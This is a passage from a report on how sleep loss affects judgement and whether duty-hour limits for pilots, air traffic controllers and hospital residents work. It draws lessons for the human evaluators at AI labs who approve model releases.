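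Participants chose correctly just as often after a week of short nights. However, when the researchers fitted mathematical models of learning to each person's choices, they found that short sleep made people respond more strongly to rewards and choose more randomly. Another review, *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025), argues that overall scores often hide changes like these. That may be true, but a change in strategy that doesn't reduce accuracy is a weak reason to restrict anyone's hours. It would be a stronger reason if it led to mistakes in harder decisions, which the experiment did not test.

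Earlier experiments by members of the same group used a task closer to a release decision. Participants estimated a probability from the odds they already knew and a new piece of evidence. After short sleep, they gave less weight to the evidence and relied more on the odds. If approvers behave the same way, a tired approver who already believes a model is safe would be slower to change their mind.

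Sleep loss may also change how people learn from good and bad outcomes. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 people after two nights of four hours' sleep. According to Lim and colleagues, modelling of the participants' choices showed that short sleep made them less sensitive to negative feedback. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* also found that sleep-deprived people made poor use of negative feedback. Lim and colleagues themselves found a stronger response to rewards instead. Either change would give good outcomes more weight relative to bad ones.

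### Why the experiments disagree

The length of time without sleep explains some of the disagreement. Studies found the strongest effects on judgement in people who had been awake for one or two nights. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (Wüst et al., 2024) reviewed milder sleep loss, combining 44 studies of people who had two to six hours available for sleep on a single night. They were sleepier and less alert afterwards. The European Sleep Research Society (ESRS) notes that more complex tasks may be unaffected, but that few of the studies included such tasks.

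Experiments on risk show the same pattern. In *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, 34 people played a card game in which they had to learn to avoid risky decks. They learned quickly when rested but chose very differently after two nights awake. In *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, one sleepless night made people's choices slightly more random but no riskier. *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction* found that short sleep had little effect on teenagers' choices. Tired people may take more risks only after they have missed a great deal of sleep.

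The effect of sleep loss also depends on the type of task. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* proposes that sleep-deprived people have difficulty linking a choice to its outcome. They could then follow a logical argument in front of them but still fail to learn from their recent decisions. This would explain why Harrison and Horne's players lost the game even though they passed the reasoning test.

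Recovery may depend on how people lost the sleep. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, kept 40 people awake for 40 hours, then allowed them three hours in bed, and eight the next night. Each morning, participants had to release a mouse button when a picture matched a rule, and hold it down otherwise. They still made more errors after the three-hour night, but were back to normal after the eight-hour one. So a short sleep before a decision meeting is not enough to recover from an all-nighter.

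### Programming after a sleepless night

In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment closest to the daily work of an AI lab. They recruited 45 computer science undergraduates in Italy; 23 agreed to stay awake the night before the task, and 22 slept normally. Starting at 9 a.m., everyone had 90 minutes to write a program that turned English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. The researchers then ran 13 hidden checks on each program.

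Reaction tests suggested that eight of the 23 had not lost a night's sleep, so the main analysis left them out. The programs of the remaining 15 passed 14 per cent of the checks on average, or about two out of 13, compared with 29 per cent, or about four, for those who had slept. Including the eight made little difference.

The sleepless students also made more corrections to basic errors in their code. They did less work overall and were less likely to follow their training and write a test before each piece of code, but chance could explain both differences. One student said the problem was simple but thinking about it was very difficult.

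The estimate that a night without sleep halved the quality of students' code has a wide confidence interval, so the true effect could be anything from small to very large. The students also chose their own groups. The two groups had similar grades and experience, but people willing to skip a night's sleep for an optional exercise may differ in other ways. Six of the sleepless students recorded no programming activity, compared with one of the others. Those six may have given up because they were tired and had nothing to gain, which a professional with a launch the next day would be less likely to do.

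### The two-process model

Many alertness models, the formulas that airlines use to screen schedules, are based on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély introduced in 1982. The first process is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The second is the body's daily rhythm, which makes it easier to stay awake at some hours than at others.

Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, give the equations and their standard values. Sleep pressure, $H$, runs from 0 to 1. If it starts at $H_0$, then after $t$ hours awake it is

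$$H = 1 - (1 - H_0)\,e^{-t/18.2}$$

and after $t$ hours asleep it is

$$H = H_0\,e^{-t/4.2}$$

The smaller number in the second equation means that pressure falls much faster during sleep than it rises during the day.

The daily rhythm, $C$, is a wave that repeats every 24 hours. If it reaches its lowest point at 6 a.m., which is typical for young adults, then at clock time $h$ it is

$$C = -0.12\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(h-6)}{24}\right)$$

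Sleepiness is sleep pressure minus the circadian rhythm, $H - C$. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* uses the same formula with a slightly larger circadian amplitude.

Suppose two colleagues normally sleep from 23:00 to 07:00. On that routine, the model gives each of them a pressure of 0.62 at bedtime and 0.09 on waking. One night, one of them works until 02:00, by which time her pressure has risen to 0.68. She sleeps for five hours, which lowers it to

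$$0.68 \times e^{-5/4.2} = 0.21$$

Both get up at 07:00. At 23:00 they have been awake for 16 hours, and their sleep pressures are

$$\text{after eight hours' sleep: } 1 - (1 - 0.09)\,e^{-16/18.2} = 0.62$$

$$\text{after five hours' sleep: } 1 - (1 - 0.21)\,e^{-16/18.2} = 0.67$$

The colleague who slept for eight hours would not reach 0.67 until about 01:30. By this measure, losing three hours of sleep is like working two and a half hours later the following night.

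The next table adds the daily rhythm and shows what happens if they stay up until 03:00. The last row is for someone who sleeps from 02:00 to 07:00 every night for weeks.

| Sleep | Pressure at 07:00 | Pressure at 23:00 | Sleepiness at 23:00 | Sleepiness at 03:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Five hours, one night | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Five hours, every night | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

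In this model, time of day affects sleepiness more than one short night does. A well-rested person at 03:00 is considerably sleepier than someone at 23:00 who slept only five hours. A lab that wanted to prevent decisions made when people are sleepiest would get more from banning approvals in the middle of the night than from asking whether people had slept well the night before.

### Limits of alertness models

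The last row of the table shows a serious weakness in the model. The model predicts that weeks of five-hour nights leave a person hardly sleepier than one such night, because higher sleep pressure falls faster during sleep, so the nightly fall soon matches the daily rise. But Van Dongen's participants kept getting worse for two weeks.

Van Dongen and colleagues found that a running total of excess time awake fitted their results better than the two-process model. Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total hours people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 a day. Someone who sleeps for five hours is awake for 19, which adds about three hours a day to the total, or 44 over two weeks. The running total therefore predicts much worse performance on the fourteenth day of a sprint than on the second, whereas the two-process model predicts little difference. A lab that used an alertness model to plan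 a sprint would need one that included this build-up.

The standard equations also describe an average person, and their values for how fast sleep pressure rises and falls come from a study of only eight people. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, 2004) reported that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, much like a personal trait. Two evaluators with the same hours could therefore differ greatly in how impaired they are.

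The equations leave out workload, so sixteen hours of reading test records produce the same sleep pressure as sixteen hours on a beach. They also leave out coffee, bright light and motivation, although the model's creators suggested that these can help people stay awake under high sleep pressure. The model estimates sleepiness but doesn't convert it into a chance of misreading a test. Airlines can check a model's predictions against measurements from their own crews, and an AI lab would have to do something similar before relying on one.

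### From volunteers to expert teams

Most participants in these experiments were young, healthy and new to the task. Lim and colleagues excluded anyone with poor sleep, symptoms of depression or a recent history of shift work, and told participants not to have caffeine for at least 12 hours before the tests. These precautions are sensible in research, but they make the participants rather unlike AI lab staff before a launch.

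Expertise could reduce the harm from sleep loss. Lim and Dinges suggest that well-practised skills and established knowledge suffer less, so an evaluator who has run the same test fifty times may still run it properly when tired. Expertise would probably help less with a result that nobody has seen before, and release decisions often depend on such results.

Real consequences might also make people try harder, although Harrison and Horne's players were highly motivated and still failed. The effect of sleep loss seems smaller in ordinary computer use than in the laboratory. Fucci and colleagues describe a study of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products that compared their sleep with their typing and clicking speed. Users were up to 4 per cent slower after one night of less than six hours, though after two such nights in a row they could take six days to recover fully. Slower typing is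 very different from worse judgement, and the study did not control how much anyone slept.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that participants worked alone, so none of them tested how well tired experts catch each other's mistakes. A rested colleague has a good chance of catching a tired person's mistake, but during a sprint the whole team may be short of sleep at once. If tired people are all slow to abandon an expected result, a second reviewer adds less protection than usual.

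## Field studies of pilots and air traffic controllers

Field researchers have measured how tired pilots and air traffic controllers become on real schedules, most of which were legal. They know much less about whether duty rules reduced fatigue, because few studies measured the same kind of crew before and after a rule changed.

### Part 117 since 2014

A good test of Part 117 would have measured passenger pilots' sleep and reaction times in 2013, before the rule took effect, and again on similar trips a year or two later. Cargo pilots, whom the FAA had exempted, could have been the comparison group. If passenger pilots had started sleeping more while cargo pilots had not, the rule would have been the likely reason.

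The published evidence on the new crew rest rule is weak. *Pilot Perceptions on Impact of Crew Rest Regulations on Safety and Fatigue* surveyed 92 pilots in March and April 2014 about the rule's effect on safety and on how tired they felt. The pilots had worked under it for only two or three months, and their opinions are a poor substitute for measurements taken before and after the change.

Francis (2024), in *A Decade of FAR Part 117*, reports on a seminar where the president of the pilots' union spoke of the rule's "tremendous success" but said fatigue was still a serious problem. An airline representative said the industry now had a much better sense of what worked. The article gives no figures comparing fatigue before and after the rule took effect in 2014.

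The best recent data come from a NASA study of short flights, described in *NASA Study Highlights Short Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* (Flynn-Evans and Hilditch, 2026). In the study, 159 pilots from four US airlines took about 8,000 reaction tests over 1,921 flights. Some trips were disrupted, meaning they included overnight flying or a switch between early starts and late finishes on consecutive days. On these trips, pilots slept about 30 minutes less than on ordinary trips and were slightly sleepier and slower to react. Their results were worst between about 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. in their home time zone.

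The small differences are encouraging, but the rule may not be the cause. The pilots averaged about 17 hours off between duties, and few trips came near the legal minimum of ten, because their airlines had negotiated stricter terms with the unions. The study therefore provides little evidence about pilots who work right up to the limits of Part 117. It also relied on volunteers, and the most exhausted pilots may be the least willing to take extra tests.

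### Why crash records cannot settle the question

Counting accidents is a poor way to judge whether a fatigue rule works, because so few occur. US air traffic controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day, but the FAA based its high estimate of the rule's benefits on only three fatal, fatigue-related passenger crashes in ten years. It expected the rule to prevent 52.5 per cent of such crashes.

Suppose they happen at random, at an average of three per decade. The chance of a decade with none, even if the rule does nothing, is

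$$e^{-3} = 0.05$$

So ten years without a crash would only just meet the usual statistical standard for saying that the rate had fallen. Now suppose the rule works exactly as the FAA predicted. The average falls to 1.425 per decade, and the chance of a decade with none is

$$e^{-1.425} = 0.24$$

About three times in four, a rule that prevented half of these crashes would fail to show it in ten years of records.

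The real crash record is even harder to interpret, because US passenger airlines had no fatal crashes between the one near Buffalo in February 2009 and January 2014, when Part 117 took effect. The recent count was already zero and could not fall. The Act that ordered the rule also raised the flying experience required of new airline pilots, and crash counts could not separate the effects of the two changes.

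### Europe's review of its own limits

When the European Union adopted new duty limits in 2014, it told its aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to keep checking whether the limits worked. EASA commissioned a two-phase study led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR).

*A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue* (Sallinen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) describes the first phase. Between July 2017 and February 2018, 265 pilots and 127 cabin crew from 24 airlines kept sleep diaries and wore wrist monitors for up to two weeks. Shortly before each descent, they rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale that US airlines also use. The researchers counted a rating of 7 (sleepy but not struggling to stay awake) or more as high.

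| Type of duty | Share of ratings at 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 15% |
| Early start | 19% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night (all) | 34% |
| Night, ten hours or less | 32% |
| Night, more than ten hours | 41% |
| Night, covering the whole circadian low | 42% |

These ratings probably matter for safety. *Merge of the Results of the Current and Previous Contract* (Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues, 2025) cites a driving experiment in which almost half the participants had a clearly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes of rating themselves 7. The same was true of nearly all participants after a rating of 8 or 9.

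The odds of high sleepiness were almost identical on long and short night duties when the researchers took one duty from each person and adjusted for age, sex and job (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.61 to 1.85). Long nights look worse in the table, which doesn't include these adjustments. Naps may have hidden some of the difference, since crews napped on 27 per cent of long nights and 10 per cent of short ones. Even so, a regulator that cut night duties from 11 hours to ten might gain little. Among crews on night duty, those who had slept more in the previous 24 hours were less likely to be very sleepy.

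The second phase covered over 220 crew at eight airlines, according to NLR's *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*. It included several other kinds of duty, such as days of more than 13 hours that began at a favourable time. On those days, 40 per cent of ratings were high. This is worrying for the American rule too, because Part 117 allows days of up to 14 hours for some morning starts. But the figure comes from 25 duties, only six of which ended before 11 p.m., and the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to more than half.

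Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025), in *Effectiveness of the Current Flight and Duty Time Limitations*, report the highest figure, close to 70 per cent, for overnight duties of more than 11 hours by crews whose body clocks were between time zones. Most of these duties were flights home from the Americas and the Caribbean. There were also very few of them.

European law caps the time a crew member may be awake at 18 hours when a flight follows a period on call at home. In the 16 such duties the researchers recorded, sleepiness was related to how much people had slept, not to how long they had been awake. Sixteen duties are far too few to justify discarding the cap, but the result suggests that someone who slept four hours could be too sleepy to work safely well before the 18-hour limit.

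Unlike the ratings, the reaction tests showed no significant difference between the duties under study and the comparison duties in either phase. Sallinen and colleagues conclude that the test isn't sensitive enough when crews take it unsupervised at work. NASA, which had many more results, did find small differences. It is also possible that sleepy crews kept up their performance. The disagreement between ratings and tests matters for fatigue risk management systems because a test that cannot distinguish a night duty from a day duty is weak evidence that a new schedule is as safe as a legal one.

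### Are the European limits effective?

NLR calls the limits "largely effective", which seems generous. Roelen and colleagues treat a higher chance of severe sleepiness than on daytime duties as a sign that a limit may be inadequate, and they found this for every type of duty they set out to examine. They do not say what share of sleepy crews would be too high, so whether 40 per cent is acceptable is a matter of judgement. Neither phase included crews from before the 2014 rules, so the study shows which legal duties are more tiring, but not how much worse things would be without the limits.

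The evidence for the general design of the rules is stronger. Longer duties, more flights and night work were all associated with more sleepiness, and the rules cap the length of a duty and lower that cap for night work and additional flights.

After the first phase, EASA said that fixed limits alone were not enough to prevent high fatigue on night flights. Airlines already had to manage fatigue on night duties of more than ten hours. In 2023, EASA's *CS-FTL.1 — Issue 1, Amendment 1* extended this requirement to all night duties and late finishes. The second-phase researchers want it to cover every duty of ten hours or more. They doubt that tightening the limits further would help, because many things besides the length of a duty affect how tired a crew is.

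The researchers may be right to favor fatigue management over stricter limits, but they have little direct evidence for it. They measured crews working under the existing limits and found the limits inadequate in places. They did not compare airlines that manage fatigue well with airlines that manage it badly, so the case for management is still mostly an inference from what makes people sleepy.

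### Commuting

After the Colgan crash, Congress asked for a study of whether commuting makes pilots tired. *The Effects of Commuting on Pilot Fatigue* (National Academies, 2011) found very little data and cautioned against using the distance from a pilot's home to the airport to judge how long the commute takes.

The distance a pilot commutes is an even poorer measure of sleep. A pilot who lives 1,000 miles away may arrive the day before and spend the night in a rented room, while one who lives 60 miles away may get up at 3 a.m. to drive in. The home addresses of Colgan's Newark pilots were therefore not enough to determine how many arrived tired.

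The National Academies had firmer evidence on sleep itself. Field studies had found that the amount pilots sleep in the 24 hours before a duty can affect their fatigue in flight, and the European study later found the same. An employer who wants to know whether someone is rested should therefore ask how much they slept in the past 24 hours rather than where they live.

### What fatigue reports can show

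Airlines also have thousands of reports from pilots who felt too tired to fly. Devine, Choynowski and Hursh (2025), in *Evaluation of a Biomathematical Modeling Software Tool for the Prediction of Risk*, examined the 354 reports that pilots at a large US airline submitted in September 2023. The researchers could link 235 of them to the 82,612 duties that crews completed on single-aisle aircraft, or about one linked report for every 350 duties.

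At United, the rate was about one in every 1,580 between 2014 and 2016. The 2023 airline may have had more tiring schedules, more trusting pilots or a different way of counting, so a regulator that ranked airlines by their reports could punish the most honest airlines.

Even on daytime duties, 15 per cent of the European ratings were high, around 50 times the rate of fatigue reports at the US airline. Much of the gap is legitimate, because a pilot can feel sleepy near the end of a flight without having been unfit to start it. Still, the ratings suggest that fatigue reports pick up only a small part of the sleepiness in the cockpit. In *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns*, the European Transport Workers' Federation also notes that the official data on safety incidents have important limitations.

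Devine and colleagues used the reports to check an alertness model. They ran it on the planned schedules, and it flagged 4,288 duties as risky. Those duties had almost three times the odds of producing a report, but only 22 of them did. Another 135 reports came from duties the model had not flagged, so an airline that relied on the model alone would have missed 86 per cent of the reports.

On the schedules that crews actually flew, the result reversed, and flagged duties were less likely to have a report. The researchers suspect that the reports themselves caused this. If a pilot reports being too tired and the airline then shortens or changes the duty, the final record shows an easy day with a fatigue report attached. Anyone who studies fatigue reports needs the original schedule as well as the final one. (The researchers' institute sells the software, so its failure to predict most reports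 is the more persuasive part of the paper.)

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers guide aircraft from screens on the ground, and their mistakes can kill people they never meet. In these ways, their job resembles an AI evaluator's somewhat more than a pilot's does, but they have to make decisions much faster than an evaluator does.

In early 2024, three sleep scientists reviewed controllers' schedules for the FAA, the controllers' employer. They included Mark Rosekind, formerly of the NTSB, and Erin Flynn-Evans, who worked on the NASA pilot study. In ten weeks they visited four facilities, held about 25 interviews and meetings, and analysed the recorded hours of more than 10,000 controllers.

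Their main target was a pattern called the 2-2-1, in which a controller works two afternoon shifts, two day shifts and one midnight shift, with each change of shift moving to an earlier start. The last day shift and the midnight shift fall on the same date. Of 21,118 midnight shifts in January 2024, 69 per cent began on a day when the controller had already worked a day shift. In older surveys, controllers reported sleeping an average of 2.4 to 3.5 hours before a midnight shift.

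Many controllers like the 2-2-1 schedule because it compresses the working week and leaves about 80 hours off. Some earlier FAA research found it no worse than the alternatives, but those alternatives were tiring too. A 1973 study, for example, compared it with five night shifts in a row.

The records also show that one controller worked all 70 days of the ten-week period and that another apparently had only 50 minutes off between two eight-hour shifts. In all, 442 shifts began after less than eight hours off. The panel cautioned that its data needed checking and did not explain why these schedules had occurred.

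Breaches were rare, however. About 99 per cent of morning shifts followed at least nine hours off, as the rules required, and 99.6 per cent of same-day midnight shifts followed at least eight. FAA policies allowed even the 70-day run. Most of the fatigue risk came from schedules that complied with the rules, so better enforcement would have done little to reduce it. The panel asked for longer breaks and an end to the 2-2-1 schedule.

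### Longer breaks without enough controllers

The FAA acted immediately on breaks between shifts, issuing a directive on 19 April 2024 that required at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 hours off before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days (FAA, 2024).

The controllers' union, NATCA, had complained about fatigue for years but objected to how quickly the FAA was introducing longer breaks. NATCA (2024) said that the FAA had not modelled how the change would affect staffing. The union warned that if longer breaks left gaps in the schedule, managers would fill them with compulsory overtime, and the new policy would be "nothing more than window dressing". Six-day weeks were already common because there were too few controllers.

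In July the two sides reached an agreement for the following year's schedules. The FAA (2024) promised 10 hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments. The three scientists praised the agreement.

Part of the agreement lasted only one year. Flying's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* reports that the FAA and the union shortened the break before a midnight shift from 12 hours to 10, starting in fiscal year 2026, to make staffing more flexible. NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) says the 12-hour break after a midnight shift remained, and explains that the agency needed time to hire and train more people.

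Two more hours off would have made the most tiring part of the 2-2-1, the midnight shift that follows a day shift, very hard to schedule. If a day shift runs from 5:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m., a controller with 10 hours off can start a midnight shift at 11:30 p.m. With 12 hours off, the earliest start is 1:30 a.m., well into the night. The 10-hour break allows the midnight shift as long as the day shift starts early, but it leaves the controller trying to sleep in the afternoon and evening, when the body clock makes that difficult.

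The union's worry about overtime was also reasonable. Cheng (2025) says that staffing was below target before that autumn's government shutdown and that many controllers were working mandatory overtime and six-day weeks. A controller can have ten hours off every night and still build up a sleep debt by the sixth day. The National Academies' *Actions From Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages* credits the FAA with lengthening breaks and starting to remove the worst schedules. It also recommends that Congress fund a stronger fatigue risk management system and scheduling software that would make better use of existing controllers.

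A study for EASA covering 1,414 controller duties concluded that by 2023 European countries had put the EU's fatigue rules for controllers into practice without significant difficulty. The rules cost employers an estimated €16 million from 2020 to 2022, and they recruited about 30 extra controllers to comply. But the pandemic had greatly reduced air traffic for much of that time, which must have made it easier to give controllers more rest.

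### India's new rules for pilots

India tried to tighten its limits for airline pilots in two stages, in July and November 2025. The new rules raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 and cut the limit on a pilot's weekly night landings from six to two. IndiGo, the country's largest airline, did not have enough pilots available to fly its schedule under the second stage, and in early December it cancelled thousands of flights. The regulator responded by exempting IndiGo from some of the night limits until 10 February 2026, so its pilots lost much of the new protection at night about five weeks after gaining it.

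Other Indian airlines coped much better with the limits, so the cancellations don't show that the limits were too strict. India had published the rules in January 2024, which gave IndiGo nearly as long to prepare as US airlines had for Part 117, so a lack of warning wasn't the problem either. Once passengers were stranded, the regulator had little choice but to relax the rules. It could have avoided that position only by checking months earlier that the airline had enough pilots.

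## Hospital trials of shorter shifts

India tightened the limits for all its airlines at once, so no pilots stayed under the old rules for comparison. Medicine has better evidence, because researchers in North America have randomly assigned trainee doctors, or whole training programmes, to different limits on working hours and then counted errors and deaths. Aviation has no such trials. Doctors also spend much of their time interpreting incomplete evidence, so their work is closer to an AI evaluator's than a pilot's is.

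Four American trials had conflicting results. In one, shorter shifts greatly reduced serious errors, but in another, doctors on shorter shifts made more errors. In the other two, relaxing the limits on shifts made little difference to deaths.

American doctors train in hospitals for several years as residents, and are called interns in their first year. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which approves training programmes, limits their hours. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) traces how the limits have changed. In 2003 the council limited shifts to 24 hours, plus up to six more for certain duties. In 2011 it cut the limit for interns to 16 hours, and in 2017 it went back to allowing 24 to 28. Residents may work up to 80 hours a week, whereas Part 117 limits pilots to 60 hours of flight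 duty and European law limits doctors to 48 hours of work.

### The Boston trial

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two work schedules for interns in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the usual schedule, three interns shared the work of each unit. They were on duty overnight every third night and were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the same work. They were scheduled for at most 63 hours a week and worked about 16 hours at a stretch. Each intern spent three weeks on the usual schedule in one unit and three weeks on the new schedule in the other, with schedules matched to units at random.

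Physicians followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours and recorded suspected errors. Two other physicians, who did not know which schedule the intern was working, then classified each one. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 100.1 on the short shifts (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). The gap was widest for diagnostic errors, which were 5.6 times as frequent on the long shifts, although that figure rests on only 27 errors. Diagnosis is also the part of the job most like reading test results. One intern calculated that a patient had taken in 20 ml more fluid than had come out, and reported that the patient was stable. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid, and a senior resident redid the calculation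 and got 2,000 ml.

Colleagues caught more than half of the serious errors before they reached the patient. That may be why the trial found almost no difference in actual harm. Across both units, the rate of preventable injuries was 38.6 per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 38.5 on the short ones. But the trial was too small to establish whether shorter shifts reduce injuries, since it had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent difference in those that interns caused. The physicians who observed the interns also knew which schedule was in use, which could have affected what they noticed.

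### Two national trials of flexible hours

After the 2011 limits took effect, two much larger trials tested whether hospitals could safely relax them. One of these, the FIRST trial, randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to the standard limits or to flexible rules that let interns work longer than 16 hours. The results, published in 2016, showed no difference in deaths or serious complications. Daitch and colleagues report that residents on flexible rules were less happy with their rest and their time away from the hospital, but no more likely to think that fatigue affected safety. The ACGME dropped the 16-hour limit for interns in 2017.

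The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in the 2015–16 academic year. Programmes in the flexible group kept the 80-hour weekly cap but had no limit on shift length and no required time off between shifts.

The trial's main outcome was the share of Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) who died within 30 days. In the flexible programmes, this went from 12.6 per cent in the year before the trial to 12.5 per cent during it. In the standard programmes, it went from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent. The researchers set a margin beforehand, as airlines do when comparing a new flight with a legal one, and would call flexible hours "noninferior" if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than one percentage point. The upper limit of the disadvantage was 0.93 points, so flexible hours narrowly met this standard.

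A margin of one percentage point equals ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The result is compatible with flexible hours having no effect, but also with nine extra deaths per 1,000, so a hospital director could reasonably find it less reassuring than "noninferior" sounds.

*Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019) measured the sleep of 398 interns at 12 of the programmes for two weeks. Interns slept an average of 6.85 hours a day on flexible rules and 7.03 on standard ones, a difference of about ten minutes. The two groups rated themselves about equally sleepy and had similar numbers of lapses on a short reaction test, but the estimate for lapses was too uncertain to rule out that the flexible group was less alert.

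Interns had some very short nights that the averages don't show. Emery, who covered the trial for *Physician's Weekly*, reports that around the second day of an extended overnight shift, interns on flexible rules slept 5.12 hours and those on standard rules 7.35. Long, in *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents’ Sleep or Patient Safety?*, reports that the interns on flexible rules made up the lost sleep on days off. This keeps their sleep debt from growing, but it doesn't help a patient who needs a decision on the second day, before the intern has caught up.

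The trial also looked at education, because critics of the limits feared that interns who went home earlier would learn less. The two groups of interns did not differ significantly in test scores or in time spent on direct patient care. Interns liked the flexible rules less, as the title of I.M. Matters' *Flexible duty-hour policies associated with higher dissatisfaction among interns* (2018) indicates. Burnout was high in both groups, so the lead researcher suspected causes other than duty hours, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (2018).

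### ROSTERS: more sleep and more errors

The Boston researchers then tried to repeat their result on a larger scale. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports their ROSTERS trial in six paediatric intensive care units across the United States. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a schedule with no shift over 16 hours, in random order. Observers watched the residents for 72,102 hours, more than twelve times as long as in Boston.

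Each week, residents on the new schedule worked 61.9 hours instead of 68.4 and, as intended, slept almost four hours more. The share of days on which they got less than four hours' sleep fell from 25 to 9 per cent. They also did better on tests of attention.

Doctors on the short shifts still made more serious errors, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and periods, the rate on short shifts was 1.53 times the rate on long ones (confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). Other staff in the units also made more errors.

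The average combines widely different results from six units. In three units, residents made more errors on short shifts, with adjusted rates 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90 times those on longer shifts. Two units showed no difference, and in the sixth, the error rate was about three quarters lower on short shifts.

The residents were better rested, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the extra errors. Something else about the new schedule must have outweighed the benefit of sleep, and the obvious candidate is the number of patients per doctor.

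### Patients per doctor

In Boston, the researchers had added a fourth intern to keep the daily workload constant. Each unit in ROSTERS worked out its own staffing, and the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8.

| | Boston (2004) | ROSTERS (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2, in one hospital | 6, across the US |
| Patients per doctor on short shifts | About the same | Up 31% |
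| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, long shifts | 136.0 | 79.0 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, short shifts | 100.1 | 97.1 |

Shorter hours account for only part of that 31 per cent increase. If the same residents each work about 10 per cent less, the number of patients per doctor should rise by roughly 10 per cent. The units were also about 7 per cent busier during the short-shift months. Together these would bring the number of patients per doctor to about 7.9, so the rest of the increase presumably came from how the units drew up their rosters.

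The pattern across units fits the workload explanation. Errors rose in the three units where residents started with the most patients and fell in the unit where they started with the fewest. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, investigator Charles Czeisler said that residents at one site started with four or five patients each and those at another with ten. He said that adding a quarter to the heavier load brings it to "a breaking point".

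The researchers then tried to estimate the effect of the short shifts with workload held constant. They included the number of patients per resident in their statistical model in three ways. In the table, a figure above 1 means more errors on short shifts.

| How the model handled patients per resident | Relative risk of a serious error |
|---|---|
| Left out (main analysis) | 1.53 |
| As a continuous number | 0.54 |
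| In four bands | 0.74 |
| In three bands | 1.32 |

Short shifts either cut errors by almost half or increased them by a third, depending on the method. The researchers call the model unstable and the finding exploratory. They had only twelve workload figures, one average for each unit on each schedule. The model also had to account for the unit, the schedule and the period, which left very little information for isolating the effect of workload.

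After adjustment for patients per doctor, the trial's three figures disagree too much to support any conclusion about the size or direction of the effect, and none is really a finding of no difference. Some later accounts simplify this result. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, by a French panel on intensive care staffing, describes the trial as showing no difference between the schedules after that adjustment.

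Researchers usually adjust for confounders, which are factors that happen to differ between two groups and distort the comparison. Here the adjustment was for workload, which was heavier partly because of the new schedule. The unadjusted result, which is bad, is the relevant one for hospitals that shorten shifts without adding enough staff. The adjusted result is an attempt to estimate the effect in hospitals that do add enough. An employer deciding whether to cap hours needs to know which kind of hospital it resembles.

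### What gets lost at a handover

With shorter shifts, doctors also hand patients over more often, and the incoming doctor may not learn something important. A resident who admits a patient at noon may notice an odd test result, but the one who takes over at 9 p.m. will know about it only if the first resident wrote it down or mentioned it.

Handovers probably don't explain the ROSTERS result by themselves. All six units handed over more patients each evening on the new schedule, but only three had more errors. In Boston, serious errors fell even though handovers increased there too and often went badly. The researchers had given the interns a standard form and an hour of overlap, but the interns never fully adopted the form, and the night intern often didn't know the history of patients admitted that day.

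Better handovers do seem to prevent errors, though. The best-known method is I-PASS, in which the outgoing doctor covers five things in order:

- **I**llness severity, or how sick the patient is
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list, or what remains to be done
- **S**ituation awareness, including plans for what might go wrong
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

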